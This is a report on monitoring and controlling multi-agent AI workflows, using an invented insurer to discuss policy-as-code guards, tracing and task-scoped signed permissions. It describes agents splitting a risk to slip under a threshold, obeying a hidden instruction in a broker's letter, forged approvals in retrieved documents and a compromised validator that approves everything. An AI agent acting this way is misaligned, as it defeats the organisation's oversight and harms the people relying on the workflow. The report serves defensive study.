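# Monitoring workflows in which AI agents call other agents and models: how departures from policy are detected and stopped

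## What a machine-to-machine workflow is and why people see so few of its cases

In a machine-to-machine workflow, programs pass a case from one to the next until one of them acts on it, usually without a person reading it along the way. Ordinary software has worked like this for decades, for instance in payroll and card payments. AI agents are newer. An agent is a program built on a large language model that chooses its own next steps and can call tools, models or other agents. A chain of agents can price a risk and issue an insurance policy in less time than a clerk needs to open the file. The organisation that runs the chain still has rules that every case must follow, and it is responsible for the cases that break them. Monitoring means finding those cases and stopping them, if possible before they take effect.

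### Agents, tools and handovers

The smallest unit is the model call, in which a program sends text or data to a model and gets an answer back. Many products make model calls without containing an agent. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* reserves the word "agent" for systems in which the language model controls how the work proceeds, which excludes simple chatbots and sentiment classifiers. A tool is a function that an agent can call. Some tools only fetch data, for example by querying a database, while others change something, such as a customer record. An agent can also serve as a tool for another agent.

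When one agent brings in another, it may wait for the result and then carry on, keeping control throughout, or it may permanently transfer the case along with the conversation so far. OpenAI calls only the transfer a handoff. This report uses "handover" for both because they raise much the same concern for oversight. In each, data passes from one component to another, and the receiver takes it more or less on trust. A step is one model call, tool call or handover. The workflow is the whole arrangement, and a run is one case passing through it once.

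Anthropic's *Building effective agents* uses "workflow" more narrowly, for models and tools that follow code paths a developer set in advance, and contrasts these with agents, where the model directs the process. The distinction matters because a tester can list every route through a fixed pipeline, and a check between the second and third steps will run on every case. When an agent chooses the next call, nobody has such a list. The agent may skip a lookup, repeat it, or call something its designers did not expect. Anthropic recommends fixed workflows for well-defined tasks where predictability is important. Many real systems are probably mixtures, with a set order of stages and free choice within each.

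A person who asks an assistant to book a flight reads the reply and may notice that the date is wrong. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), an open standard for messages between agents, does not require a person in that role. In the A2A Project's *Key Concepts in A2A*, the "user" may be an automated service, and the client that acts for it may itself be an agent. The client receives the called agent's messages and finished outputs but need not know anything about its tools, memory or inner workings. OpenAI's guide describes agents that halt on failure and return control to the user. If the user is another program, control does not return to a person unless somebody has built a route to one.

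### One application, from form to policy

Later sections return to the following invented example. An insurer receives 5,000 applications a day from small businesses. It handles them with an intake agent, a data-gathering agent, an outside risk-scoring service, a pricing agent and a binding agent, which commits the insurer to provide cover. The insurer's policy sets three rules for the workflow. Any risk with an insured value above $1 million must go to a human underwriter. The workflow must screen the applicant against sanctions lists, the official registers of people and firms with whom business is illegal, before it binds cover. New exposure may not exceed $20 million per postcode per day.

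For example, a bakery might want $850,000 of cover for its building and ovens. The intake agent reads the form and the attached lease and produces a structured record with the name, address, trade and insured value. It passes that record to the data-gathering agent, which looks up the company register, past claims, details of the building and the sanctions lists, and adds what it finds. The record then goes to the scoring service, which belongs to another firm. This service is a model but not an agent, because it only returns a number, such as 0.31, and makes no choices. The pricing agent gets the record and the score, and adds a premium and terms. Finally, the binding agent receives the whole file, issues the policy, sends the documents and takes the first payment.

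Until binding, the last stage, the workflow has only read, calculated and written notes in its own file, except that it also sent the bakery's data to the outside scoring service and cannot get it back. Binding gives the bakery cover and adds $850,000 to the postcode's total for the day. An error caught before binding only needs to be corrected, but afterwards the insurer may have to pay a claim.

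Suppose the bakery's true figure was $1.2 million and the intake agent dropped a zero. The record still has a well-formed number in the correct field. The scoring service and the pricing agent process that number correctly, and the binding agent correctly finds that $120,000 is below the limit. Four of the five components worked correctly, but a risk that should have gone to an underwriter was accepted without one reviewing it.

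People at the insurer review 50 of the 5,000 cases each day, or 1%. At ten minutes a case, that fills one reviewer's working day, and reading all 5,000 would take more than a hundred reviewers. When the insurer approved the workflow, 0.2% of cases broke a rule, and this measured rate is the baseline for later comparison. At that rate, ten cases a day break a rule, and a random daily sample of 50 would contain one about every ten days.

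### Why checking each component is not enough

Components that each do well when tested separately can still produce many faulty cases together. Suppose that each of the five gets 99% of cases right and that their errors are independent. The chance that a case passes through all five without an error is then 0.99⁵, or about 95.1%, and the remaining 4.9% amount to some 245 faulty cases a day. Most of these would break none of the three rules, since a wrong trade code or a slightly low premium also counts as a fault, so the figure is consistent with a baseline of ten violations. To keep faults of every kind down to ten a day, each component would have to be right about 99.96% of the time.

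Counting only five steps is also generous, because an agent may make several model and tool calls within its stage, and each one lowers the chance that the whole run succeeds. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, a ten-step run succeeds 90.4% of the time (*The Six Sigma Agent*, 2026), and the chance of a flawless run drops below one half at 69 steps (*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 2026). Steps may also be less than 99% reliable. In *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, Santos (2026) tested agents on value-added tax decisions that split into five subtasks, and the best arrangements got 83% of the final answers right. Five independent steps that were each right about 96% of the time would give the same result. The test was a pilot with 40 synthetic cases and one family of models, so it is weak evidence about insurance.

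The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that errors are independent. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) treats the formula as an aid to intuition, because one early misreading tends to spoil everything that depends on it, and says the true figure may be above or below the product. The answer depends on what the 99% measures. If it is each component's overall rate on live cases, including those with bad inputs, clustered errors reduce the number of faulty cases. At one extreme, all five components fail on the same 1% of cases and only 50 a day are faulty. At the other, the errors never coincide and 250 are faulty, so independence is already close to the worst case. If the 99% instead comes from tests on clean inputs, a cascade changes how wrong a faulty case becomes but not how many cases are faulty, because a case is faulty from its first error onwards and the chance of reaching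 the end without one is still 0.99⁵.

The count exceeds 250 only if the components do worse in service than in testing, which is a real concern. In *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2025), most of the failures that a pipeline never recovered from began with a flawed plan in the first step, and the rate of such flaws varied widely by task. GPT-4o, an older model, introduced an error in about 11% of cases on one set of questions and in 40% on another.

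Faults also differ in how visible they are to the rest of the chain. When Santos injected faults on purpose, every arrangement of agents withstood timeouts and the outage of a shared tool. But a single invented record in the correct format lowered accuracy in all of them, most of all where many narrow agents shared the work. The bakery's missing zero is this kind of fault.

A later step may repair an earlier error. If every component did its own work correctly 99% of the time and also repaired half of the errors already in the file, about 95 cases a day would still end up faulty. Even if components repaired every earlier error, about 50 would remain, because no later component can correct the last one, which in the example binds cover.

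An estimate of half is probably optimistic. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* collects evidence that agents often fail to recover from a first mistake and rarely catch their own errors. In one set of coding runs, GPT-4's edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. Hard tasks cause both the first failure and the second, so the paper does not attribute the whole gap to the first error.

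A separate checker is the usual remedy, and Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, gives a formula for the accuracy of a step that has one:

p′ = p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cr

Here p is the step's own accuracy, c is the share of its errors that the checker catches, and r is the share of caught errors that the checker repairs. The share of correct steps that the checker flags by mistake is f, and b is the share of those false alarms in which its "correction" damages good work. Dastidar's company, Leni, tested its own product on 400 spreadsheet tasks and measured a catch rate of about 0.20 and a repair rate of about 0.75, and observed no damage from false alarms. These rates are per task, but if they also held for each of the insurer's five steps, the daily count would fall from 245 to about 209.

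False alarms could easily undo that gain, because there are 99 correct steps for every faulty one. If a checker with the same catch and repair rates also flagged 2% of correct steps and spoiled a tenth of those, it would raise the count to about 257, which is worse than having no checker.

There is less direct evidence that compounding errors make real chains fail than the formula's popularity suggests. In *Less Is More* (2026), which concerns questions about program code, an agent that chose its own tool calls took 4.8 steps on average and matched the correct result in 25.0% of trials, against 58.3% for a competing design. The paper offers compounding as an explanation, noting that 90% accuracy per step would give roughly 59% overall, but acknowledges that it did not isolate the effect experimentally. By the same calculation, a 25% result requires steps that are right only about 75% of the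 time, so an accumulation of small errors can't be the whole explanation. The paper also describes agents that fetched a large, half-relevant set of results and then reasoned wrongly about it, and agents that kept exploring without reaching an answer.

### How common agents that act have become

Nobody outside the firms concerned can count the chains that resemble the insurer's. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, approached the question indirectly by studying the tools that developers publish for agents. These tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the dominant open standard for connecting agents to outside systems, in which a small program called an MCP server offers one or more tools. Stein found 73,338 candidates on the code-hosting site GitHub and a registry called Smithery, and kept the 19,388 that were working servers. These offered 177,436 tools from November 2024 to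 February 2026. A language model sorted the tools into those that read data, analyse it or act on an outside system. Fourteen people with degrees in machine learning labelled samples of 100 tools without seeing the model's answers, and agreed with the model's classification 81% of the time.

Only 36% of the published tools take actions, but their share of downloads rose from 27% to 65% in 16 months, and from 21% to 71% among tools from registered companies. (*How are AI Agents used?*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary of the same work, gives 24% instead of 27%.) The number of servers that can execute payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. The UK AI Security Institute gives 46 for January 2025 and more than 1,200 for January 2026, and notes that many of these servers deal in cryptocurrency, where a payment may be impossible to reverse.

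The rise in downloads deserves some caution because Stein had no record of whether agents called the tools once they were installed. The method also counts one installation as a use of every tool on the server. Thirteen servers account for 79% of the downloads from one of the two package registries in the study, so a few popular packages for controlling a web browser could change the total substantially. About 90% of server downloads are for software and IT work, and 5% are for business, finance and customer service. Stein warns that the data may mostly reflect what developers are trying out rather than what firms run every day.

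The data leave out tools that firms build for themselves, such as the insurer's binding tool, so a thousand insurers could have one without it showing up. That many probably don't yet. AM Best, a credit-rating agency for insurers, told US state regulators in August 2026 that agentic AI in the industry was still mostly in early pilots, according to the minutes of NAIC (2026), the regulators' association. Stein cites a survey in which 68% of firms that deploy agents restricted them, typically to no more than ten steps before a person intervened. That limits long runs, but an agent could bind the bakery's cover in well under ten steps.

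## What counts as policy, and which rules a machine can check

The policy of a workflow is the set of rules that the organisation requires it to follow, whether written in plain language or in code. The insurer's rule on values above $1 million is policy whether it appears in an underwriting manual or in software. An agent's instructions, by contrast, are the text that a developer gives the model to read. They may repeat the rule, but an agent that has read it can still bind a $1.2 million risk without an underwriter. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) describes instructions as making bad courses of action less likely without preventing any of them. The agent's goal can even conflict with policy. If the goal is to complete the application, for example, waiting for an underwriter delays it.

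The insurer must obey the law whatever its manual contains. Screening is its own way of complying with sanctions law, while the $1 million threshold is a business choice that management could change. A workflow can follow policy and still break the law, for instance if the manual omits a list that the insurer has to screen against, and monitoring against policy would not detect this.

A rule must also be definite enough for a monitor to tell from the trace, the ordered record of all steps in a run, whether the run obeyed it. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, reviewed 80 test sets for agent security and safety and found that 61% stated no rules. Another 24% gave only broad goals, such as refusing "unsafe" requests, without defining "unsafe". Company manuals are probably more definite than these test sets, but they also contain advice. *Correct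 Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026), which turned the contribution rules of software projects into automatic checks, covered all 823 mandatory rules and deliberately left out the 166 worded as "should".

### What a checker has to know

Rules differ in how much a checker must know to apply them. The table sorts the insurer's three rules by this measure and adds a fourth, that any applicant the workflow declines must get an adequate explanation.

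| Rule | What the checker needs |
|---|---|
| An insured value above $1 million goes to an underwriter | The proposed action and the current record |
| Sanctions screening comes before binding | The earlier steps of the same run |
| New exposure stays within $20 million per postcode per day | Totals across all of the day's runs |
| A declined applicant gets an adequate explanation | Judgement about what the text means |

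Checking the threshold takes one comparison when the binding agent proposes to issue the policy. But the checker reads only the record, so it won't catch the bakery's missing zero. For a risk above $1 million, the checker must also find the underwriter's approval in the record or the earlier steps.

A checker cannot tell from the binding request alone whether the sanctions screening rule was followed, because the rule requires an earlier, completed search for the same applicant with a clear result. Blocking the request also doesn't get a missing search done, so *PolicyGuide* (2026) combines its checks with a component that tracks the required steps and directs the agent to them. The check is simpler if the screening service writes a dated result into the customer's file, because the checker then only has to look for that entry in the current record instead of establishing the order of past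 events. This works only if no agent can write the entry itself.

The postcode cap can fail even when every check is correct. Two runs may read a total of $19.3 million at the same moment and each add $600,000. Both pass the check, but the total comes to $20.5 million, which is over the cap. To prevent this, the software has to check the total and reserve the new amount in a single operation.

No code can decide whether an explanation is adequate. The insurer can leave that question to a person or a language model, or replace it with a narrower rule that code can check, such as requiring the letter to give a reason from an approved list, though a useless letter could still pass. Hong and colleagues discuss the same trade-off for a customer-service rule against offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks. Code could enforce that rule by blocking compensation until the customer's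 reply is exactly the word "compensation", but this would turn away most customers who did ask.

Hong and colleagues also examined three test sets with definite policies and judged that code could enforce 93 of the 126 rules (74%): 42 of 51 for customer service, 17 of 18 for an in-car assistant and 34 of 57 for medical records. The other 33 concerned tone, invented information, set procedures in conversation, or common sense. Only 5 of the 93 enforceable rules required checking the order of steps or tracking information from one step to the next.

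That last number probably understates the need in a workflow like the insurer's. Each test set has one assistant serving one user, so a rule like the postcode cap is unlikely to appear. The classification also put some rules about order among those that code cannot enforce. Language models generated the medical policy, so its share is weak evidence about hospitals.

### A policy as a function of the path

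Kaptein and colleagues fit all of these rules into one formula. They treat each policy j as a function that runs before each action:

πⱼ(A, P, s, Σ) → [0, 1]

Here A is the agent's identity, with registered details such as its owner and purpose. P is the path so far, meaning the completed steps with their types, inputs and outputs. s is the proposed next action, and Σ is the state that all agents and runs share. The function returns the probability that taking s would violate policy j. It must be deterministic, always giving the same result for the same inputs, so that an auditor can reproduce any decision.

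An ordinary permission list is a simple case that uses only A and the type of s. The sanctions rule also needs P, and the postcode cap needs Σ. A language model that judges explanations is not deterministic, but its verdict can be added to P as another step. A deterministic policy can then require a favourable verdict before the letter goes out, although the verdict itself remains uncertain.

The bakery wants $850,000 of cover, and Σ holds a total of $19.4 million for its postcode that day. When the binding agent proposes to issue the policy, the function for the postcode cap adds the two amounts, gets $20.25 million and returns 1. If the total had been $19 million, the sum would have been $19.85 million and the function would have returned 0.

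The policy engine, the software that evaluates the policies, then combines the results into a violation score for the step:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

If the cap returns 1, the step scores 1 regardless of the other policies. The formula matters more when policies return values between 0 and 1, for example because an agent has handled fairly sensitive data. Ten policies that each return 0.05 produce a score of about 0.40, so the engine might stop an action even though every individual value is low. Kaptein and colleagues list such interactions as an open problem. The formula also gives the true probability of a violation only if the violations are independent. If all ten values reflect the same missing document, the true probability may be close to 0.05.

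Across the organisation, the aim is to do as much useful work as possible while keeping the expected sum of the runs' final scores within a budget, B. If useful work didn't count, an engine could meet any budget by blocking everything. An insurer that counted by the day and accepted its baseline would set B at 10.

A run's final score is the score of its last step. Taken literally, this definition could miss earlier violations. If the engine let a breach of the cap through at binding, the first payment, which comes later, could still score 0, and the run would add nothing to the total. To avoid this, the cap's function would also have to check P for earlier breaches.

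The paper is conceptual and has no experiments, and some of its authors work for Kyvvu, a company developing such an engine. Kyvvu's scores are ratings of seriousness that nobody has yet calibrated against violation rates. Doing so would require many runs labelled by people. The lack of calibration matters less for the insurer, whose rules on value, screening and exposure have yes-or-no answers, and Kaptein and colleagues expect most company policies to be of that kind. They also leave open what a called agent's path should pass back to the caller, which runs to stop once the budget is used up, and how to govern agents that can write code that bypasses the engine.

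### From a manual to executable checks

The insurer's manual is written in prose, so somebody has to translate it into these functions. Programmers can do this by hand, but several groups now have a language model write the first draft. *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) introduced ToolGuard, an IBM system that compiles policy documents into guard code for each tool, which runs before every call to that tool. A language model invents examples of compliance and violation, and the system regenerates the code until it handles them correctly. The guards have no access to the conversation history (*PolicyGuard*, 2026), so they cannot check rules about what happened earlier in the conversation.

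*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) adds a mathematical proof. Given the insurer's threshold rule, a model would write a Python function that allows or denies an action, and would list the values the function needs, such as the insured value and any underwriter's approval. A model would also write constraints, which are logical statements of what the function must do. One might be that the function always denies an action when the insured value is above $1 million and no underwriter has approved it.

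A validation stage then looks for ambiguities and puts them to the user. Does "insured value" include the ovens or only the building? If no user is available, a model picks the most plausible reading. Next a model writes tests, including edge cases such as a value of exactly $1 million, and corrects the function until it passes or reaches a fixed number of attempts. Last, a program verifier called Nagini tries to prove a statement of this form:

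{C_pre} p {C_post}

The proof must show that if the preconditions hold when the function p starts, p will finish and the postconditions will hold. If the proof fails, the error goes back to the model for another attempt.

Miculicich and colleagues tested VeriGuard on Agent Security Bench, a collection of attacks that try to make agents misuse their tools. With four models from 2025, no attack succeeded. No attack succeeded against a simpler guard either, which only asked a language model whether each action complied with policy, so this result is not evidence that VeriGuard's use of proof improves security. VeriGuard's advantage was that agents completed more of their tasks. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, they completed 63.3% under VeriGuard and 40.2% under the simpler guard.

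When Miculicich and colleagues added VeriGuard's stages one at a time, the first draft of the code cut successful attacks from 53.5% to about 10%. They report that the rate had reached zero before they added the proof. On a separate set of rules for web agents, VeriGuard caught at least 99% of forbidden actions, and between 5% and 9% of its denials were mistaken.

### Errors that survive the translation

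The proof shows that the code satisfies the constraints, but a model wrote both from the same sentence. If the model took "insured value" to mean the value of each building, a bakery with two shops worth $600,000 each would pass without an underwriter, and the proof would still succeed because the constraints contain the same misreading. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that a person must check the constraints. VeriGuard also uses a model at run time to extract the values from the agent's data, and that model could drop a zero as the intake agent did.

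*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, a system that enforces rules over the history of events. FORGE has the same limit, since its guarantee depends on the written rules matching what the organisation meant.

The error rate of translations is hard to estimate. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that over 90% of translations into formal languages are well-formed, but that no study has brought errors of meaning below 10% in open-ended domains. Results look better in narrow domains. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), a model translated an airline's policy into 16 rules in a single call, and the rules gave the right answer in 32 of 33 hand-written tests. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) reports that common mistakes include a lost "not", "some" in place of "all", and a reversed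 condition. Reversing the sanctions rule would turn "bind only applicants who have passed screening" into "bind every applicant who has passed screening".

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, a preprint from a company, counted defects in the raw rules that a model extracted from two customer-service policies, one for an airline and one for a shop. Of the candidate rules, 29 of the airline's 79 and 7 of the shop's 53 named real tools but could not work as written. One rule, meant to require that the customer be authenticated first, blocked every tool, including the two that perform authentication. A stronger model made some of the same mistakes, and one of its rules would have refused every call to any of the airline's 14 tools. Yu and colleagues caught these defects with a simple comparison of each rule against the list of tools and their inputs.

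That comparison cannot detect a rule that works but has the wrong meaning. A telephone company's policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request, but the model produced a rule that forbade sending the request if a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues found the error by applying the rule to old runs in which an unguarded agent had completed its task. The rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests.

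This kind of replay finds rules that are too strict. A rule that is too lax, like the one that counts each building separately, blocks nothing and so attracts no attention. Compliance figures can also hide a lax rule if they count runs to which it does not apply as passes. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* avoids this by recording such cases as "inapplicable". If 100 of the insurer's 5,000 daily cases exceed $1 million and ten of those skip the underwriter, the compliance rate is 99.8% across all runs but only 90% across the runs to which the rule applies.

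A policy check that is too strict can also look successful. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) translated the 88-rule medical policy of Hong and colleagues into code, using one automatic critic to check for logical contradictions and another to check meaning. They replayed recorded runs through the code, and in one condition it blocked all 89 runs that tried to change a record. The study did not measure whether agents could still do their work, so this result could come from a thorough check or from a faulty one that blocks too much.

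Until recently, few researchers looked at whether the policy being enforced was itself correct. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (July 2026) found that every enforcement paper it reviewed assumed it was. The practical safeguard is still to have a person read the rules and write test cases with known answers, but even that doesn't catch every mismatch. *LEANGUARD* (2026) put 45 customer-service rules into code that people reviewed and corrected, and two of them were still stricter than the original policy.

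### Conflicts, loopholes and changes

Even a correct translation leaves cases that the manual did not settle. Suppose the insurer also promises its brokers that renewals will be bound on the day they arrive, and a $1.3 million renewal comes in after the underwriters have gone home. FORGE would block it, because its deny rules override its allow rules. It applies a default when no rule either denies or allows an action. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) instead ranks its approval policies and applies the highest one that matches. Either method determines what the gate does, but the insurer still breaks one of its own rules, and only a person with authority over the manual can write the exception.

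Conflicts between rules can also go unnoticed. If one rule lets underwriters open only screened files, and another delays the screening of large risks until an underwriter has accepted them, no large risk will ever be insured. Yu and colleagues check rules one at a time, and note that two rules that deadlock each other this way load without an error.

An agent can also follow a rule's wording and defeat its purpose. For example, it might insure the $1.2 million bakery under two policies, with $700,000 for the building and $500,000 for the contents. If the rule applies to each policy separately, a checker will correctly report no violation, because it can't enforce a purpose that isn't written into the rule. The insurer can reword the rule to cover the total for the same premises, but the checker then needs data from other runs, as it does for the postcode cap. Kaptein and colleagues assume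 that agents do not plan their way around thresholds, and call that assumption fragile.

Finally, suppose the insurer lowered the threshold to $750,000 yesterday. A bakery was quoted for $850,000 of cover the day before the change, and the cover is due to be bound today. In Kaptein and colleagues' scheme, a new rule applies to all agents immediately, so this case now needs an underwriter. The trace records which version of the rule was in force at each step. To honour earlier quotes, the insurer has to write that exception into the new rule.

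The code may also lag behind the manual. Langflow's *Policies (Beta)*, the documentation for a product that includes ToolGuard, describes one mode that generates guard code from the written policies and another that reuses code from an earlier run. In the second mode, an edit to the manual has no effect until someone regenerates the code, which can introduce new errors. Kaptein and colleagues recommend first running new policies in a mode that only flags violations. That is reasonable for a lower threshold, but the insurer has to block a name as soon as it joins a sanctions list.

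## Recording who called whom, with what data and on whose authority

A monitor can confirm that sanctions screening came before binding only if it has a record of what the run has done so far. An investigator needs the same record a month later to find out why a bakery worth $1.2 million was insured as if it were worth $120,000. A conventional program can write everything to one log file. The insurer's workflow has five components, one of them at another firm, and each keeps its own log, so someone has to join the logs to follow a case from the form to the policy.

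### How a trace crosses from one agent to the next

Tracing software gives each run and each step its own identifier. It also records each step's parent, which is the step that started it. When the data-gathering agent calls a sanctions search, the agent's step is the parent and the search is its child. These links connect the log entries into a tree with the whole run at its root.

Each call has to carry the run identifier, because the called component has no other way to identify the run it is serving. *Trace Context*, a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard, defines a message header for this called `traceparent`. The header holds a version number, a 32-digit run identifier, a 16-digit identifier for the calling step, and flags that indicate, for example, whether the caller is recording the run. The called component keeps the run identifier, creates a new identifier for its own step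 and records the caller's step identifier as the parent. If it then calls something else, it sends the same run identifier with its own step identifier.

Agents that communicate through A2A over HTTP can send this header without any change to the protocol. *Tracing Remote Agents*, from the documentation of the agent-building framework AG2, describes how steps on both sides of a call then share one identifier and appear in a single view. The Model Context Protocol puts the same value in a request field called `_meta`, which can also hold "baggage", extra labels that travel with the identifier.

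None of this guarantees an unbroken trace. The A2A guidance for businesses says agents "should" pass the header on, which in standards is a recommendation. According to Model Context Protocol's *Server Context*, the official Ruby library for MCP delivers the identifier unchanged, but the developer has to connect it to any tracing software. If one component drops the header, the steps below it start a new tree with a different identifier, and an investigator has to match the two trees by time and the applicant's name.

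The components also need common names for what they record. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes such names and calls a step a "span". Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers creating an agent, calling an agent and executing a tool. Greptime (2026), a database company, reports that version 1.41 added a span for a whole workflow. The fields include the agent's name, identifier and version, the model that the caller requested and the model that answered. The requested model might be "gpt-4" and the answering model "gpt-4-0613", and only the second name identifies the version that priced the bakery.

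OpenTelemetry still marks its GenAI conventions as in development. It moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, and Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, found no official release there by 21 August. Software that follows an older version should keep using that version by default, so two components of one workflow may use different names for the same field.

As of April 2026, the agent conventions had no fields for the version of a prompt, the policy in force or the permission that an agent used, all of which an insurer needs. TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader* contrasts a developer, who can see which build of an agent ran, with an auditor, who cannot see who authorised it or within what limits. The insurer can add its own fields, but an outside firm's software won't fill them in.

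### One application as a trace

The table shows an invented trace of the bakery's application. The insurer's software starts each of the five stages in turn, so the parent of each stage is step 1, which represents the whole run. Each row would also have a start time, an end time and the run identifier.

| Step | Parent | What ran, with versions | Permission used | Input | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
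| 1 | None | Whole run (policy 31) | Standing approval from the head of underwriting | Form, lease, broker's letter | Cover bound |
| 2 | 1 | Intake agent (model A-5, prompt 12) | Read this application | Form, lease, broker's letter | $850,000; sprinklers (unverified broker statement) |
| 3 | 1 | Data-gathering agent (model A-5, prompt 20) | Look up this applicant | Result of step 2 | Summary: "The bakery has sprinklers" |
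| 4 | 3 | Sanctions search (lists of that morning) | Search this name | Applicant's name | No match |
| 5 | 1 | Outside scoring service (version not stated) | Send this record | Results of steps 2 to 4 | 0.31 |
| 6 | 1 | Pricing agent (model B-2, prompt 9) | Write premium and terms | Results of steps 2 to 5 | Premium with sprinkler discount |
| 7 | 1 | Binding agent (model A-5, prompt 15) | Read this file, propose cover | Whole file | Proposal to issue the policy |
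| 8 | 7 | Policy-issuing tool (policy 31) | Issue one policy to this applicant, up to $850,000 | Proposal from step 7 | Policy issued |

To reconstruct the decision, an investigator starts at step 8 and works backwards through the inputs. The sanctions search covered the right name and finished before the tool issued the policy. The insured value came from step 2. If the intake agent had dropped a zero from a $1.2 million application, the row for step 2 would show $1.2 million on the input form and $120,000 in the result, and anyone who compared them would find the fault within a minute.

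That comparison is possible only if the trace includes the messages' contents. OpenTelemetry makes recording them optional and warns that they probably include personal data. Without them, the trace would still show that the intake agent ran, for how long, on which model and with how much text, but it would not include the $1.2 million or $120,000 figures.

Engineers who use traces to find slow or broken software often keep only a sample, because storage costs money and many failures are alike. A sample is little use for explaining individual decisions. If the insurer kept a random 1% of its traces, it would have no record for most of the customers who complained. Recording the eight steps above for every application would produce 40,000 entries a day. Real agents would add more, since they make several model calls within each stage, but text on that scale is cheap to store.

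### What a summary does to a label

Provenance is the record of where a piece of data came from and what was done to it. In the table, the broker claims in a letter that the bakery has sprinklers, and the intake agent correctly records this as an unverified broker statement. The data-gathering agent then leaves that label out of its summary. Its sentence about the sprinklers doesn't contradict the letter, but the pricing agent gives a discount as if an inspector had visited the building.

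A label in the text survives only if every agent that rewrites the text repeats it. It is more reliable to store the claim in its own field, with its source and status in separate fields that agents can read but not write. Ordinary code then copies all three from stage to stage. When code calculates a new value from several old ones, it can give the result the weakest status among them, so a replacement cost based on one audited figure and one guess is marked as a guess.

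This works less well for free text, because any sentence in a summary may draw on anything the agent read. The insurer probably does better to put the facts that affect price or a rule into labelled fields and let agents summarise the rest. Marking the whole summary as unverified would be cautious, but nearly every application includes an unchecked claim, so nearly every summary would have the mark and people would soon ignore it.

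An agent must also not accept a label just because the text contains one. Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, tested a chain in which one agent retrieved a document and a second judged a summary of it without knowing the source. In some trials the document contained a forged approval with a confidence score and a claim about its own origin. Software that stores the source separately from the text would record that the approval, the score and the claim all came from an outside document.

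### A permission for one task

Suppose all the insurer's agents shared one account that could read any file and issue any policy. The permission column would then have the same entry in every row, and readers would learn nothing from it. The account would also be dangerous, because the data-gathering agent could issue policies although its job is only to look things up. If a letter from the broker, who can't issue policies, contained a hidden instruction to issue the policy at once, the agent might follow it. When a component with few rights gets one with more rights to misuse them, security engineers call the problem a confused deputy, a term that Hardy introduced in 1988.

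The remedy is to give a called agent only the rights that its current task requires. The data-gathering agent can then look up one applicant but has no right to bind cover for anyone. *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from the agent-infrastructure project AGNTCY, warns that even without an attacker, an agent with a legitimate goal can find an illegitimate way to reach it, and that attaching rights to the agent instead of the task allows this.

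A signed, single-use permission can enforce the limit. When the bakery's file is ready, an authorisation service checks it against policy and writes a short message, m. The message names the run, the action (issue a policy), the applicant, the maximum value of $850,000, an expiry time and a random number that the service never uses again. The service then calculates a code from the message and a secret key, k:

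c = HMAC(k, m)

HMAC is a standard function whose result nobody can feasibly predict without the key. The binding agent receives the message m and its code c and presents them to the policy-issuing tool. The tool recalculates the code from m, and the result won't match c if someone has changed $850,000 to $1.2 million. The tool then compares the run, action, applicant and value in the message with the request, and checks the expiry time. It also looks for the random number in a list of used ones and adds it in the same operation, for the same reason as with the postcode cap.

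With HMAC, the tool needs the secret key to check a permission, and anyone who steals that key can forge permissions. Public-key signatures avoid this by using one key to sign and another to verify. In either case, the signature proves only that someone with the signing key approved the message. If the authorisation service approves whatever the binding agent requests, the permissions will be genuine but provide no protection.

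The agent protocols leave most of this to the organisations that use them. In version 1.0 of A2A, an agent can pause mid-task to request authorisation, and the request can pass up the chain of callers until it reaches someone who can decide. But according to AGNTCY, the specification does not define what the permission covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it.

Kubernetes is a system for running software across many machines. Kube Agentic Networking, a project for agents on Kubernetes, proposes sending the identifier of the user who delegated authority along with the trace, as baggage. This helps an investigator see on whose behalf a distant step acted, but it doesn't prove it, because baggage is unsigned and any component along the way can change it. The identifier also goes to outside firms, such as the scoring service, unless someone removes it.

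### An experiment with a compromised reviewer

Safin and colleagues built a chain of four roles to see how far a deception would travel. A Supervisor written in ordinary code passed each task to a Researcher that retrieved information, a Validator that approved or refused the task, and an Executor that carried it out on a database of 1,000 email records. The Researcher and the Validator both ran on Gemma 4, an open model. The team ran the full set of 60 tasks, 36 safe and 24 unsafe, three times.

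As a defence, the Executor required a signed, single-use permission bound to the task and independently looked up whether policy allowed the action. Safin and colleagues call this lookup the policy oracle.

In the first attack, Safin and colleagues replaced the Validator with a routine that held the signing key and approved everything. The Executor carried out all of the unsafe tasks without the defence, but none of them with the defence in place, when it still completed all of the safe ones. The Validator remained compromised throughout, which they report separately as a "judgment bypass rate" of 100%. The rate was bound to be 100% because the routine never consulted the model.

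The team tested each half of the defence alone, with one run over the 60 tasks. The signed permission alone gave the same result as no defence, because an attacker with the key could sign anything. The policy oracle alone gave the same result as the full defence. Signed permissions should still help against attackers without the key, but the team did not test this.

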